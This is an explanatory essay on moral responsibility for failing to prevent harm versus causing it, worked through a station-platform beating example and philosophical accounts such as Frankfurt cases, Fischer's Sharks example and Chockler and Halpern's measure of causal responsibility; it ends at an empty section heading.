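# Responsibility for Failing to Stop a Harm and Responsibility for Doing It

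## What is the difference between failing to stop a harm and doing it?

People hold one another responsible for what they do, and also for some of what they leave undone. A driver who runs a man over has to answer for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), a passer-by with a mobile phone comes upon a car accident and calls nobody. She also has to answer for her conduct, but in a different way. She hurt no one, so if she deserves blame, it is for not calling for help. Moral philosophers discuss such cases in terms of acts and omissions, doing and allowing harm, and complicity. Lawyers ask when a failure to help is a crime, and psychologists study how people judge such failures. The question also arises in technical work, because many people now have the job of watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs.

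Suppose one man beats another on a station platform. A stranger stands within reach of an alarm and does not press it. A friend of the attacker keeps lookout by the stairs. A guard whose job is to watch the station's cameras sees the beating and does nothing. The attacker is the perpetrator (lawyers say "principal"), the person whose own act does the harm. The stranger is a bystander, someone who is aware of the harm, takes no part in it and could try to stop it. The lookout is an accomplice, someone who contributes to another person's wrong in a way that makes him a party to it. The guard is also a bystander, but he has a role duty, a duty to act that comes from a job, a relationship, a promise or having created the danger.

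Suppose the victim later confronts all four. He can say "you beat me" to the attacker and "you helped him" to the lookout. He can say "you could have pressed the alarm" to both the stranger and the guard, but he can add that pressing it was the guard's job.

### What the blame is about

A person can be blamed for their own act or omission, for the injury the victim suffered, or for what somebody else did. There is little need to separate these for the attacker, because his own act was the beating, and the beating broke the man's ribs. The lookout himself only stood by the stairs and watched for police, which on most evenings harms nobody. The victim's complaint against him is so serious because it also covers the attacker's act. How one person comes to share in another's wrong is the problem of complicity, which has its own conditions.

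The stranger can truthfully say that he never touched anyone, which answers the charge that he took part in the beating but not the charge that he failed to raise the alarm. In *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*, Kleinig (1986) draws the same distinction in terms of fault, saying that a person who fails to act is at fault, though we may hesitate to say that the outcome was his fault until we know more.

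Suppose a second traveller further down the platform had immediately pressed another alarm, and help had arrived before the victim suffered more than a bruise. There would then be hardly any injury to blame anyone for. But the stranger would have behaved exactly as he did before, and the complaint that he stood next to an alarm and didn't press it would be just as valid.

The philosopher Douglas Husak, in a letter that Kleinig quotes, thought that the law could punish failing to give aid whether or not harm followed, just as it punishes a driver who ignores a stop sign even if he hits nothing. Kleinig doubted that this makes harm entirely irrelevant. He argued that the law should enforce this expectation rather than some other because failing to meet it makes injuries worse, or at least more likely. That seems right, but it concerns our reason for wanting people to press alarms. A person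 could still deserve blame only for not pressing one, and not for any harm that followed.

Some philosophers would blame nobody for the injury itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for the moral quality of their "willings" and never for what those lead to. A would-be assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird would then be as blameworthy as one who kills his target, if the two had the same aims and motives. On this view, even the attacker deserves blame for what he set out to do rather than for the broken ribs, and the stranger deserves blame for choosing to leave the alarm alone. We can fault the stranger for that choice without settling whether Khoury is right. It is harder to say whether the stranger must also answer for part of the injury, because that depends at least partly on whether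 doing nothing can cause a harm.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" tends to blur this difference. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the problem with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Boxer quotes and analyzes in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, the courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The meaning changes almost from sentence to sentence. For example, calling the storms responsible doesn't mean that they deserve blame.

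One of Hart's senses of responsibility is mental capacity, which the doctors vouched for. All four people on the platform are sane adults, so this sense doesn't distinguish between them. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, lists causal, moral, role and legal responsibility, which suits the platform case better. The part of moral responsibility that matters here is blameworthiness.

- Causal responsibility is having made a difference to whether the harm occurred. The attacker's fists broke the ribs, so he has it beyond dispute.
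- Blameworthiness is deserving blame for an act, an omission or an outcome. The stranger is a candidate for it if he saw the beating, could safely have reached the alarm and had no good reason to leave it alone.
- Role duty is what the guard had before the attacker ever came down the stairs.
- Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. The attacker and the lookout can expect a prosecution, while the stranger, under the Anglo-American rule that Kleinig describes, is safe from one unless he already had a legal duty to act.

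Role duty differs from the others because it looks ahead. Lagnado and Gerstenberg contrast it with causal responsibility, which looks back at what a person contributed. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, adds that such duties are often to achieve a result, not merely to try. A ship's captain, for example, has to get the people on board to their destination. If the guard's job is like that, he has fallen short of it whenever a passenger leaves the platform in an ambulance, even if he did everything he could. It would be strange to blame him in that case.

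The senses are still connected. Tognazzini observes that neglecting a role duty may make a person responsible for the results in any of the other three senses, and may then give him new duties. So the guard who ignores his screen may be part of the explanation of the injuries, deserve blame for them, face a court, and owe the victim money. Each step needs its own argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She may be blameless even though she caused it.

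Verb tense can help a little in showing which kind of responsibility is meant. Boxer reports Hart's observation that saying a living person *was* responsible for an outcome means that he caused it, while saying he *is* responsible means that he is liable for it. The headline "Guard responsible for platform attack" omits the verb, so readers can't tell from the grammar whether the guard is said to have caused the attack or to be liable for it.

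### When not doing something is an omission

During the beating, the stranger does not press the alarm. He also does not eat an ice cream or speak Hungarian, to use two of Kleinig's examples. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, uses "omission" for any event, action or thing that does not occur, so all three would count. This broad definition is useful for asking what an absence is and whether it can cause anything, but it is far too broad for questions of blame.

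Kleinig's account of "failing to act" is narrower. A person fails to do something if and only if

1. he does not do it, and
2. others could reasonably expect it of him, because people in his position ordinarily do it, or because he has a responsibility or an obligation to do it, or because morality requires it of him in some other way.

An omission, in the sense that matters for blame, is a failure of this kind. The guard meets the second condition on two grounds, because watching is his responsibility and guards who see a beating ordinarily raise the alarm. The stranger has no such job, and if most travellers in that city look away, custom gives no reason to expect him to act either. He meets the condition only if morality requires people to give help that involves almost no sacrifice. Kleinig thinks it reasonable to expect this of people, though he grants that its foundations are disputed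 and leaves them largely unexamined. Someone who denies that strangers owe each other any help should conclude, on this definition, that the stranger omitted nothing. The definition therefore does not settle whether the stranger is at fault, but it shows that the disagreement would be about whether morality requires him to help.

Michael Gorr objected to Kleinig that it is not improper, only silly, to say that a man who could be eating an ice cream is omitting to eat one. Kleinig replied that it is also misleading, because it suggests that somebody had reason to expect him to eat one. The reply seems good, since most of us, if told that a man had omitted to eat an ice cream, would wonder who had expected him to eat one.

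James Hallmark raises a deeper objection, using the case of a man who misses an appointment because he has had an accident. Nobody reasonably expects people in accidents to keep their appointments, so Kleinig's own definition implies that the man did not fail to keep his. Kleinig answers that the man did fail, and that the accident excuses him. Hallmark's reading has some appeal, but Kleinig's has the advantage of separating whether someone fell short of an expectation from whether we should hold it against him.

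Kleinig then distinguishes failing from related concepts. To *refrain* from something is to consciously leave it undone despite having the ability, the opportunity and some reason to do it. To *omit* something also requires ability and opportunity, and good reason to believe that one had both, but it need not be conscious, since people can omit things by forgetting them. To *let* a harm happen is to fail to intervene in a chain of events that will otherwise produce it, while able to prevent it and knowing that it is likely. Where to draw the line between letting a harm happen and doing it is a further, much disputed question.

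If the stranger is asleep on a bench, he does not press the alarm, but he does not omit to press it either. Kleinig gives the example of a strong swimmer asleep beside a pond, who does not omit to rescue a drowning man if he has no responsibility for watching the pond. A guard asleep at his screens is just as unable to raise the alarm as the stranger, yet he does omit to raise it. Kleinig says the same of a lifeguard who drinks himself incapable, because he once had the ability and lost it by doing something contrary to what others could reasonably expect of him. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, asks whether responsibility for an omission can be basic or must always derive from responsibility for some action that led to it. The sleeping guard's responsibility seems derived, at least if he could have kept himself awake, but it is not obvious that the same is true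 of a guard who watches the whole beating.

Most people would say that the sleeping guard let the beating happen, and Kleinig's remark about the pond suggests that he would agree. But Kleinig's definition of letting something happen requires knowledge, and the guard didn't know about the beating. Perhaps it is enough that the guard knew, when he closed his eyes, what tends to happen on unwatched platforms.

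### Wrong, hard to justify, and blameworthy

Kleinig warns that a person doesn't deserve blame just because he omitted to do something, since a more important demand may have overridden what was expected of him. Suppose the stranger was holding on to a toddler who was heading for the edge of the platform. He still omitted to press the alarm, but he did nothing wrong.

Judging that someone acted wrongly is different from judging that he deserves blame, and Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, shows how we get from the first judgment to the second. If someone drives into your parked car, you can demand an explanation straight away, and he owes you one; Duff calls this answerability. Whether you may blame him depends on what he says. If he swerved to avoid a small boy, he has a justification, because hitting the car was the right thing to do. If his steering failed although he had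 maintained the car conscientiously, he has an excuse, because he had no good reason to hit your car but was not at fault. If he swerved to avoid a snail, he has explained himself, but you may still blame him.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes an excuse somewhat differently, as an indirect appeal to reasons. The agent admits that he lacked good enough reason to act as he did, but claims he had good reason to be so frightened or upset that he acted that way. A stranger frozen by terror could offer this excuse, but the one with the toddler doesn't need it. People who do harm can also have a justification or an excuse. If the man on the ground had come at the attacker with a knife, the blows may have been justified, in which case the attacker did harm but no wrong.

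Philosophers disagree about how far a person can do wrong without deserving blame. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke describes a sober driver who is keeping to the speed limit on an unfamiliar route. Half thinking about a problem at work, she misses a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. Clarke's opponent, Julie Tannenbaum, would class cases much like this one as "mere moral failure". On Tannenbaum's view, the agent in such a case fails to meet an obligation, but no blameworthy trait or motive explains the lapse, so she neither acts wrongly nor deserves blame. Clarke rejects both conclusions. He argues that the passenger had a claim on the driver not to be harmed in this way, so she wronged him and therefore acted wrongly. He thinks she also deserves blame because, although she was watching the road, she was not paying close enough attention. She could easily have paid closer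 attention, since nothing such as illness or exhaustion prevented her.

The same question arises about a guard who was neither lazy nor indifferent, but whose attention wandered for the minute that the beating lasted. Clarke's argument that the guard wronged the victim looks strong. His argument for blaming the guard is weaker, because it depends on resentment being a fitting response to someone who cared as much as he should have and simply lapsed, and people's reactions to that differ. Clarke allows that we should respond differently to such a person than to someone who acts from ill will, but he holds that some of the same emotions, including anger, can be fitting in both cases.

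The remaining verdict is that conduct is hard to justify, meaning that only a very strong reason could make it permissible. Conduct can be hard to justify without being especially blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates this with an example from Warren Quinn. You have a right that the police not enter your home without permission, and you have the same right against ordinary citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, yet a wholly unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse than one by a neighbour. Quinn's explanation is that blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how strong a reason it would have taken to override the right.

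So even if beating a man needs a much stronger justification than leaving an alarm alone, we can't infer from that how much blame the attacker and the stranger deserve when neither had a good reason.

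## When is a bystander to blame for doing nothing?

The stranger on the platform deserves blame for doing nothing only if he knew or should have known about the beating, could have helped, could have done so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, and had a reason or a duty to help. Most people would accept something like this list. The main difficulty is the second condition, that he could have helped. Philosophers have argued about it for more than forty years, although it sounds like the simplest of the four.

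### What he knew

*Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2022) calls an omission witting if the person makes a more or less clear-eyed decision not to interfere, or at least knows that something bad will probably happen and doesn't try to prevent it. An omission is unwitting if it comes from inattention, negligence, a mistaken belief or poor judgment.

A stranger who watches a beating without setting off the alarm knowingly fails to act. He doesn't need to know who started the fight, but he must know that it is a beating, not two friends fooling around, and that there is an alarm. Suppose an old "out of order" sign makes him believe the alarm doesn't work. Clarke suggests that responsibility may require a person to be aware that he could act if he intended to or, more weakly, not to believe that he couldn't. Either version excuses the stranger, at least for not using the alarm. If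 he had never thought about whether the alarm worked, only the weaker version would allow him to be held responsible. The weaker version seems better, since otherwise people could escape blame by not thinking about what they could do.

A person is sometimes to blame for not knowing about a harm. The guard should have known about the beating because it was his job to look. The stranger had no duty to watch the platform, so he is not to blame if he had his back turned and his headphones on. But he would be to blame if he had heard a scream and turned the music up.

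### What helping would cost, and why it falls to him

Risk or inconvenience excuses a bystander only if even the easiest action that might have helped would have involved too much of it. Pulling a violent man off his victim is dangerous, and few people would blame a stranger for not attempting it. But he could also have pressed an alarm, shouted, or phoned the police from the street. Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, describes a man who sees a mugging from his apartment window and decides not to call the police, perhaps because he might have to go to the station and be a witness. That inconvenience is real, but it obviously doesn't excuse him.

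It is harder to say what gives someone a reason to help. Bonicalzi and De Caro point out that a person could, if he wanted to, comfort all his Facebook friends, give more to charity after watching the news, and feed his friends' cats over a weekend. He may knowingly do none of these things, and we don't blame him for every one of these failures. Sometimes he is to blame because he has a role duty. If he had promised to feed one of the cats and it starved, he would be at fault. But someone who merely happens to witness a crime has no such duty. Bonicalzi and De Caro discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, which 38 people watched without helping, according to a newspaper report whose accuracy others have questioned. None of them had agreed to protect her. Bonicalzi and De Caro conclude that a person is responsible for knowingly failing to act if and only if he could and should have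 intervened.

This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us when someone should intervene. In the stranger's case, the beating happens in front of him, he is one of very few people who can help, and pressing the alarm takes a second. None of this is true of someone watching the evening news. Someone who thinks that strangers owe each other nothing will not be persuaded, but he would also have to say that a passerby owes nothing to a child lying face down in a puddle.

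### Could he have helped?

Suppose somebody has cut the telephone line of Fischer's witness without his knowing it. He decides not to call the police, though he couldn't have reached them anyway. Fischer thinks the witness is not responsible for failing to reach the police, but is responsible for not dialling the number and for not trying. The same goes for the stranger if the alarm's wires had come loose the night before. The victim could still complain that the stranger didn't even try, but it would be false to say that the stranger could have raised the alarm.

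Peter van Inwagen reached the same verdict about a similar case. He called the general rule the Principle of Possible Action: a person is morally responsible for not doing something only if he could have done it. The matching rule for actions, that a person is responsible for doing something only if he could have avoided it, is much more doubtful because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969.

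Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, describes a case much like Frankfurt's original. Black wants Jones to vote for candidate A, and secretly puts a chip in Jones's brain that he will use to make Jones vote for A if Jones starts to lean towards anyone else. Jones votes for A on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as any other voter. Cova (2017) cites several studies to support the claim that most people judge such cases this way. The usual explanation is that the chip made the vote inevitable but had no part in causing it. Similarly, if the attacker on the platform had a chip in his head that would have forced him to strike if he hesitated, but he never hesitated, nobody would excuse him because of the chip.

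According to Fischer, van Inwagen objected that an act forced by the device would be a different event from the act the person actually performs, which he could therefore have avoided. Fischer answers that the person still can't bring about the other event by intending to, and that responsibility concerns deliberate control, not what else might have happened. Van Inwagen later relied instead on a principle about facts, which *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes: someone is responsible for a fact only if he was once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. This implies that a person who never had any alternatives is responsible for no facts, which is hard to accept for anyone who shares the common reaction to Jones.

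### The sharks

If a person can be responsible for an act he couldn't have avoided, why should it matter that the alarm was dead? John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's example Sharks raises the same problem. A man called John sees a child struggling in the sea. He believes the child will drown unless he saves him, but he decides not to bother and watches the child drown. John doesn't know that sharks in the water between them would have eaten him if he had tried.

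The sharks did nothing, just as Black did nothing. But most philosophers who discuss the case conclude that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, or for the child's death. He is to blame for his decision and for not trying. Fischer compares him to a man who ignores a child without knowing that the child has just died. That man may be just as callous, but there was no longer anyone to save. Perhaps John isn't responsible for the death because blaming a bystander for a death implies that he could have prevented it, and the child would have died even if John had tried to save him.

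John may still deserve as much blame as he would if the water had been safe. Fischer separates what a person is responsible for from how much blame he deserves. On his view, a witness with a cut telephone line and a witness with a working one are responsible for different things, but they are equally blameworthy if they had the same motives and made the same choice. He says the same about two drunk truck drivers who run a stop sign, only one of whom hits a pedestrian, and he thinks an ideally fair system would make both pay equally into a fund to compensate the victim. Many people would object to the fund, but the distinction is still useful because it explains how the stranger with the dead alarm can have behaved just as badly as we first thought and yet be responsible for less.

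### Do omissions require an ability that acts do not?

In 1986 Fischer concluded that a person can be responsible for doing something he couldn't have avoided, but not for failing to do something he couldn't have done.

Frankfurt replied in a 1994 passage that *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) quotes. He agreed that John is not responsible for failing to save the child when sharks would have stopped him, but denied that this is because John was unable to save the child. In a variant of the case, there are no sharks, but if John had even started to consider saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought out of his head. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. John is still unable to save the child, but he now seems responsible for not saving him, for much the same reason that Jones seems responsible for his vote.

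Fischer gave up the asymmetry, and he and Ravizza developed a theory on which responsibility for an act or omission requires what he calls guidance control, not the ability to do otherwise. A driver who steers his car to the right has guidance control of it even if he lacks the power to steer it anywhere else. For an omission such as not saving a child, the theory sets two conditions. First, what the person does with his body must issue from a process that is his own and that responds to reasons. Second, some other way of moving his body must have been such that it would have prevented the result, assuming that no new event, such as someone else's intervention, started another chain of events leading to the same result. In Sharks, John does not meet the second condition, because the sharks were already in the water. In Frankfurt's version he meets it, because swimming out would have saved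 the child.

Clarke thinks this theory gives the wrong answers when we vary the obstacles. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a bad man would have released them if John had jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza count the release as a new event, leave it out, and hold John responsible for not saving the child. But if one of the sharks would have rammed the gate open by itself, John would seem no more responsible than in the original case, and Clarke doesn't see why it should matter whether a man or a shark opens the gate. The theory also seems to excuse people too easily. Suppose the sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them into a pen as soon as John swam out, so he would have saved the child. If we leave out her intervention because it never happened, we have to say the sharks would have stopped him.

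Clarke instead proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if he could have done it had he intended to. John fails this test in Sharks and when the sharks are in the pen. He passes it in Frankfurt's version, where the obstacle would have stopped him from forming the intention but not from carrying it out. Clarke adds an exception because of Carolina Sartorio's example of a man who releases sharks into the water one day to make sure that nobody can save a drowning child the next. The man can't use the sharks he released as an excuse for not saving the child.

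For someone who decided not to act, Clarke suggests that the following conditions are together enough, as far as control is concerned:

1. he is responsible for deciding not to do it,
2. he had the power to intend to do it, and
3. had he intended to do it, he would have been able to.

A stranger who decides not to sound a working alarm will normally meet all three conditions. If the alarm doesn't work, he fails the third, and he is not responsible for failing to sound it unless he cut the wires himself.

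Clarke admits that his test treats omissions differently from actions, since actions have no similar requirement if Frankfurt is right. Swenson thinks this asymmetry is a problem. Suppose that Black's chip works only once Jones has formed the intention to vote for someone other than A. Jones votes for A on his own and seems responsible for doing so. He knows that in voting for A he is refraining from voting for B, so he should be responsible for that as well. But on Clarke's test he is not, because the chip would have stopped him if he had intended to vote for B. This is a good objection, because it is odd to hold Jones responsible for voting for one candidate but not for knowingly refraining from voting for the other.

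Swenson's own argument is more radical. He compares four cases: the sharks, the sharks in the pen, an observer who would have given John an irresistible urge to stay put, and a John who rescues the child on his own, though the observer would otherwise have made him do it. In each case the obstacle or the observer plays no part in what actually happens. Swenson argues that if John is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible for the rescue in the last, because there is no principled way to draw a line anywhere between them. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the usual verdict that Jones is responsible for what he does.

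One way to resist is to explain why omissions should be different. Clarke suggests that an omission is the absence of an action, and no more a special kind of action than the absence of a lion is a special kind of animal. Swenson replies that this doesn't explain why responsibility for an absence should require an extra ability. Sartorio (2003) argues in *The Causal and the Moral* that acts and omissions make people responsible under different conditions because they have different causal powers. In one example, an assassin shoots someone while a backup waits to shoot if he doesn't. The victim would have died anyway, but the assassin's shot clearly caused the death. It is much less natural to say that John caused the child's death by staying on the beach, when the sharks had already made a rescue impossible. Sartorio's explanation looks more promising than Clarke's because it identifies something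 missing in Sharks, but it depends on whether, and when, doing nothing can cause a harm.

It matters little who is right when we judge actual bystanders, because nobody on the platform has a chip in his head and all of these philosophers should agree about the dead alarm. We need to know what would have happened if the stranger had reached for the alarm.

### When he never decided anything

Many people fail to act without ever deciding not to. *The Significance of Unintentional Omission* (Benchimol 2012) describes a woman in Ohio who put her two-year-old daughter in the car one hot August morning to take her to day care, as she usually did. That day she also had to buy doughnuts for her colleagues, and the last time she could remember thinking of her daughter was just before she changed lanes for the bakery. The girl stayed in the car all day and died.

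On a widely held view, blame for an omission like this must trace back to something the person did earlier. This works well for a drunk driver, who may have lost control of his car by the time he hits someone but was sober when he started drinking. It also works for the sleeping guard and the stranger who turned his music up. But Bonicalzi and De Caro report Manuel Vargas's worry that the earlier choice is often too remote from the later failure for the person to have foreseen it. In the Ohio case, the obvious earlier choice is the decision to buy doughnuts, which wasn't wrong. A defender of tracing can reply that the mother is therefore not to blame, and many of us would be glad to agree, but it is harder to excuse every guard who forgets to look at one of his screens.

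Clarke doubts that all such blame has to be traced. If he forgets to buy milk on the way home, he may be directly responsible for not buying it, provided that nothing tampered with his thinking, he still had the power to intend to buy it, and he would have been able to buy it if he had intended to. If the shop had run out of milk, he wouldn't be responsible for coming home without it. Clarke claims only that people may be directly responsible for not doing something they could have done, not that they are directly responsible for forgetting.

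Benchimol argues that someone is responsible for an unintentional omission if it reflects that person's judgment of how much certain reasons matter. One of his examples is a man who forgets his anniversary, which distresses his partner. Benchimol uses "responsible" to mean only that we can morally assess the man for forgetting, so whether he deserves blame is a further question.

This seems right about some forgotten anniversaries, but it is hard to believe that the mother forgot her daughter because she thought her daughter didn't matter. Benchimol himself calls her case difficult. Clarke's suggestion could cover both cases, but then people may have to answer for lapses that reveal nothing bad about them. Perhaps unwitting omissions are not all blameworthy for the same reason.

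### Excuses

An excuse removes blame entirely if it shows that the bystander didn't meet one of the conditions for blame. Otherwise, the excuse usually only reduces the blame. J.L. Austin remarked that few excuses clear us completely.

Ignorance removes blame if it is genuine and the person is not at fault for it. If the stranger reasonably took the beating for a scene in a student film, he is not to blame, though he may feel terrible later. If he told himself it was a film because he didn't want to get involved, the mistake hardly excuses him.

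Suppose the attacker points a gun at the stranger and tells him to stay out of it. On Robert Nozick's account, this is coercion only if the attacker communicates a threat and intends the stranger to recognize it, and the stranger stays out of it at least partly for that reason. A stranger who is merely frightened by the sight of the attack hasn't been coerced. Frankfurt held that a threat is coercive only if its victim is incapable of defying it. Most threats don't meet that condition, because they make pressing the alarm less attractive without making it impossible. But the stranger has a good excuse even if he could defy the threat and weighs the matter calmly, because getting shot is far more than anyone could reasonably expect him to risk. Once the attacker has gone and the danger is over, he no longer has that excuse for not calling an ambulance. A lesser threat, such as a shove or a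 shouted insult, may reduce the blame for not pressing the alarm, but it doesn't excuse him for failing to phone the police from the street.

A stranger frozen by terror has an excuse even if nobody threatened him. If he can't move, or can't even form the intention to move, he could not have helped and is not to blame, though he may reasonably regret it for years. Ordinary fear only makes pressing the alarm harder, so a man who was badly frightened but could still have pressed it deserves some blame, though less than one who couldn't be bothered.

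## Does doing nothing cause the harm, and what if many people stand by?

If the stranger had pressed the alarm, the beating would have stopped before the attacker broke any ribs, so the stranger's inaction seems to be one of the causes of the injury. As Sartorio points out, we ordinarily think that a lack of rain can cause a drought and that a mother can cause her child's death by not feeding the child, and most philosophers agree. The objection that doing nothing can't cause anything would rule out both of these cases. If omissions can be causes, we still need to know which omissions cause which harms.

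### Too many causes

On the simplest test, called a counterfactual test, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This makes the stranger's and the guard's failures to act causes of the harm, but also the inaction of everyone else who could have stopped the beating. Suppose a retired boxer spent that evening at home across town. He would have pulled the attacker away if he had happened to get off a train at the right moment, so on this test his evening at home was a cause of the broken ribs. Bonicalzi and De Caro pointed out that each of us could help to prevent many bad events, and on this test our failure to do so is a cause of those too.

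The test also leaves out some clear causes, such as an assassin's shot when a backup was ready to fire. David Lewis, whose theory of causation starts from the counterfactual test, dealt with this by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of steps connects them and each step passes the test. The bullet would not have been in the air without the shot, and, given that the backup never fired, the victim would not have died without the bullet, so the shot caused the death.

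Sartorio objects that tracing causation through chains of dependence counts too many things as causes. Suppose someone flips a railway switch and sends a runaway train down a side track, which rejoins the main line before the place where the victim is stuck. The death depends on the train's running down the side track, and that depends on the flip, but the flip made no difference to whether the victim died. She proposes the restriction that if something caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused that outcome. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone seem to contribute equally to the death, so neither can be a cause.

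This is an attractive account of the train, but it doesn't rule out the boxer's evening at home as a cause of the broken ribs, because coming to the station and pulling the attacker away would not have caused them.

### Which omissions count?

We could count an omission as a cause only if it breaches a norm, meaning roughly that the person should have acted or that people in his position normally do. Nobody expected the boxer at the station, so his omission would not count as a cause, but the guard's would. Courts sometimes make causation depend on fault in a similar way. In the British case of *Hughes* (2013), a car on the wrong side of the road hit an uninsured man who was driving safely, and the other driver died. Prosecutors charged the uninsured man with causing the death by driving. The Supreme Court held that causing the death required at least some fault in how he controlled his car.

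The trouble with this reply is that we have to settle what the stranger should have done before we can say what he caused. Someone who thinks strangers owe each other nothing will say the stranger caused nothing, and we can't then appeal to causation to change their mind. The reply also implies that the guard would not have been a cause if he had resigned that afternoon and stayed on the platform to wait for his train. That is hard to believe, because his inaction would have had exactly the same effect on the victim's ribs.

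Another reply is that "cause" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, a cause is anything the outcome depended on. In the narrow sense, it is something that produced the outcome, as the attacker's fists did by striking the ribs. The stranger, the guard and the boxer are causes only in the wide sense. This explains why we can say that the man would be unhurt if the stranger had stepped in, even though it is plainly false that the stranger broke his ribs. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn each drew a related line between doing and allowing harm. Neither sense picks out exactly the people who should answer for a harm, since the wide one includes the boxer and the narrow one excludes the guard and the mother who lets her child starve. But perhaps causation doesn't have to settle who is to blame. The boxer knew nothing about the beating and had no reason to be at the station, so he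 is not to blame whether or not we call him a cause.

That is probably the best reply when a single person could have prevented the harm, but it doesn't help when prevention takes more than one. In one of Sartorio's examples, a dangerous chemical is leaking at a plant, and two people can prevent an explosion only if each presses a button at the same time. Both decide to do nothing, and the plant explodes. If either had pressed her button, the plant would still have exploded, because the other didn't press hers. So on the counterfactual test neither omission caused the explosion, yet both people seem responsible for it.

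Sartorio changes the case to argue against treating each omission as a cause. The second button should now go down automatically, but it has jammed, and the one person involved again decides not to press hers. Her omission doesn't seem to have caused the explosion, because the jammed button had already made it inevitable. Sartorio thinks the causal role of her omission can't depend on whether the other button stayed up because of a callous colleague or a fault. If so, her omission didn't cause the explosion in the original case either, and a person can be responsible for an outcome that she didn't cause.

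On Sartorio's view, causation still matters because it transmits responsibility from one thing to another, but a person can be responsible for the first thing without having caused it. The explosion happened because the two people didn't both press, and each is partly responsible for that joint failure.

### Five onlookers

Now suppose that five people watch the beating and none of them helps. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure of causal responsibility that suits such cases. They introduce it with an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be strange to say that none of the votes was a cause of the victory. On their account, a vote is a cause if the result *would* have depended on it had certain other things been different. (They add a condition to exclude spurious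 causes: with those other things changed, the outcome must still occur so long as the person acts as he actually did.) The degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, each of the six would have had degree 1.

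We can apply this to the five onlookers in two versions of the case.

- One helper would have been enough. The beating would have stopped if any one of them had acted, with no other change, so k = 0 and each has degree 1.
- It would have taken three people to pull the attacker away. Two of the others would have had to step in before the outcome depended on this onlooker, so k = 2 and each has degree 1/3.

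Extra onlookers change neither figure. If fifty people watch when one helper would be enough, each still has degree 1, because any one of them could have stopped the beating. If three helpers are needed, each has degree 1/3 whether there are five onlookers or fifty. Extra attackers, however, can lower each attacker's degree. If five men attack the victim together, and any one of them would have broken the same ribs alone, then four would have had to hold back before the injury depended on the fifth, so each has degree 1/5.

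This goes against the common feeling that a crowd divides responsibility among its members, which Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. The only voter in an election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 vote both have degree 1, but the second may protest that he wasn't the only one who voted that way, and Chockler and Halpern think a finer measure might distinguish the two. A voter who makes this protest seems to confuse how much depended on him with how to divide a bill. If the five onlookers had to compensate the victim, it might be fair to ask each for a fifth of the money, but each could still have prevented the whole injury.

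According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. Their participants judged players in a triangle-counting game, so this is only weak evidence about how people judge bystanders.

We also can't use the measure to decide who deserves blame. The attacker and an onlooker who could have stopped him both have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left out people's intentions and available alternatives, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

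A less obvious problem is that the degree of responsibility depends on what we allow to vary. If we allow that the alarm could have worked, a stranger who ignores a dead alarm gets degree 1/2, because that one change would have made the outcome depend on him. Similarly, the woman who doesn't press her button in Sartorio's example gets 1/2 whether the other button is jammed or her colleague is callous. If we allow that the boxer could have taken a train, he gets degree 1. Chockler and Halpern let us exclude unreasonable possibilities, but deciding which possibilities are unreasonable is much like deciding which norms apply.

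### "Somebody must have called"

An onlooker might say that he thought someone else had already called for help. Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs with a separate measure, the degree of blame. A person's degree of blame is his average degree of responsibility across the situations he considered possible before he acted, weighted by how probable he thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

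Suppose one of our five onlookers is 90% sure that another has already called and that help will arrive in time. If he is right, the attacker won't break any ribs and he has no responsibility for the injury. If he is wrong, and he expects nobody else to act, then everything depends on him. So his degree of blame is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

In fact nobody has called, so his degree of responsibility is 1.

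Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what a person should have believed than about what he did believe. If the onlooker could see the other four standing with their hands in their pockets, perhaps he should have been only 10% sure that one of them had called, and his degree of blame would then be 0.9.

Even if his confidence was reasonable, the figure of 0.1 shouldn't reassure him much. How much blame he deserves, in the ordinary sense, also depends on how much of a burden helping would have been, which this measure leaves out. A one in ten chance that nobody has called is more than enough reason to spend a second pressing an alarm. If all five reason as he does, nobody will help the victim.

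### What bystanders do

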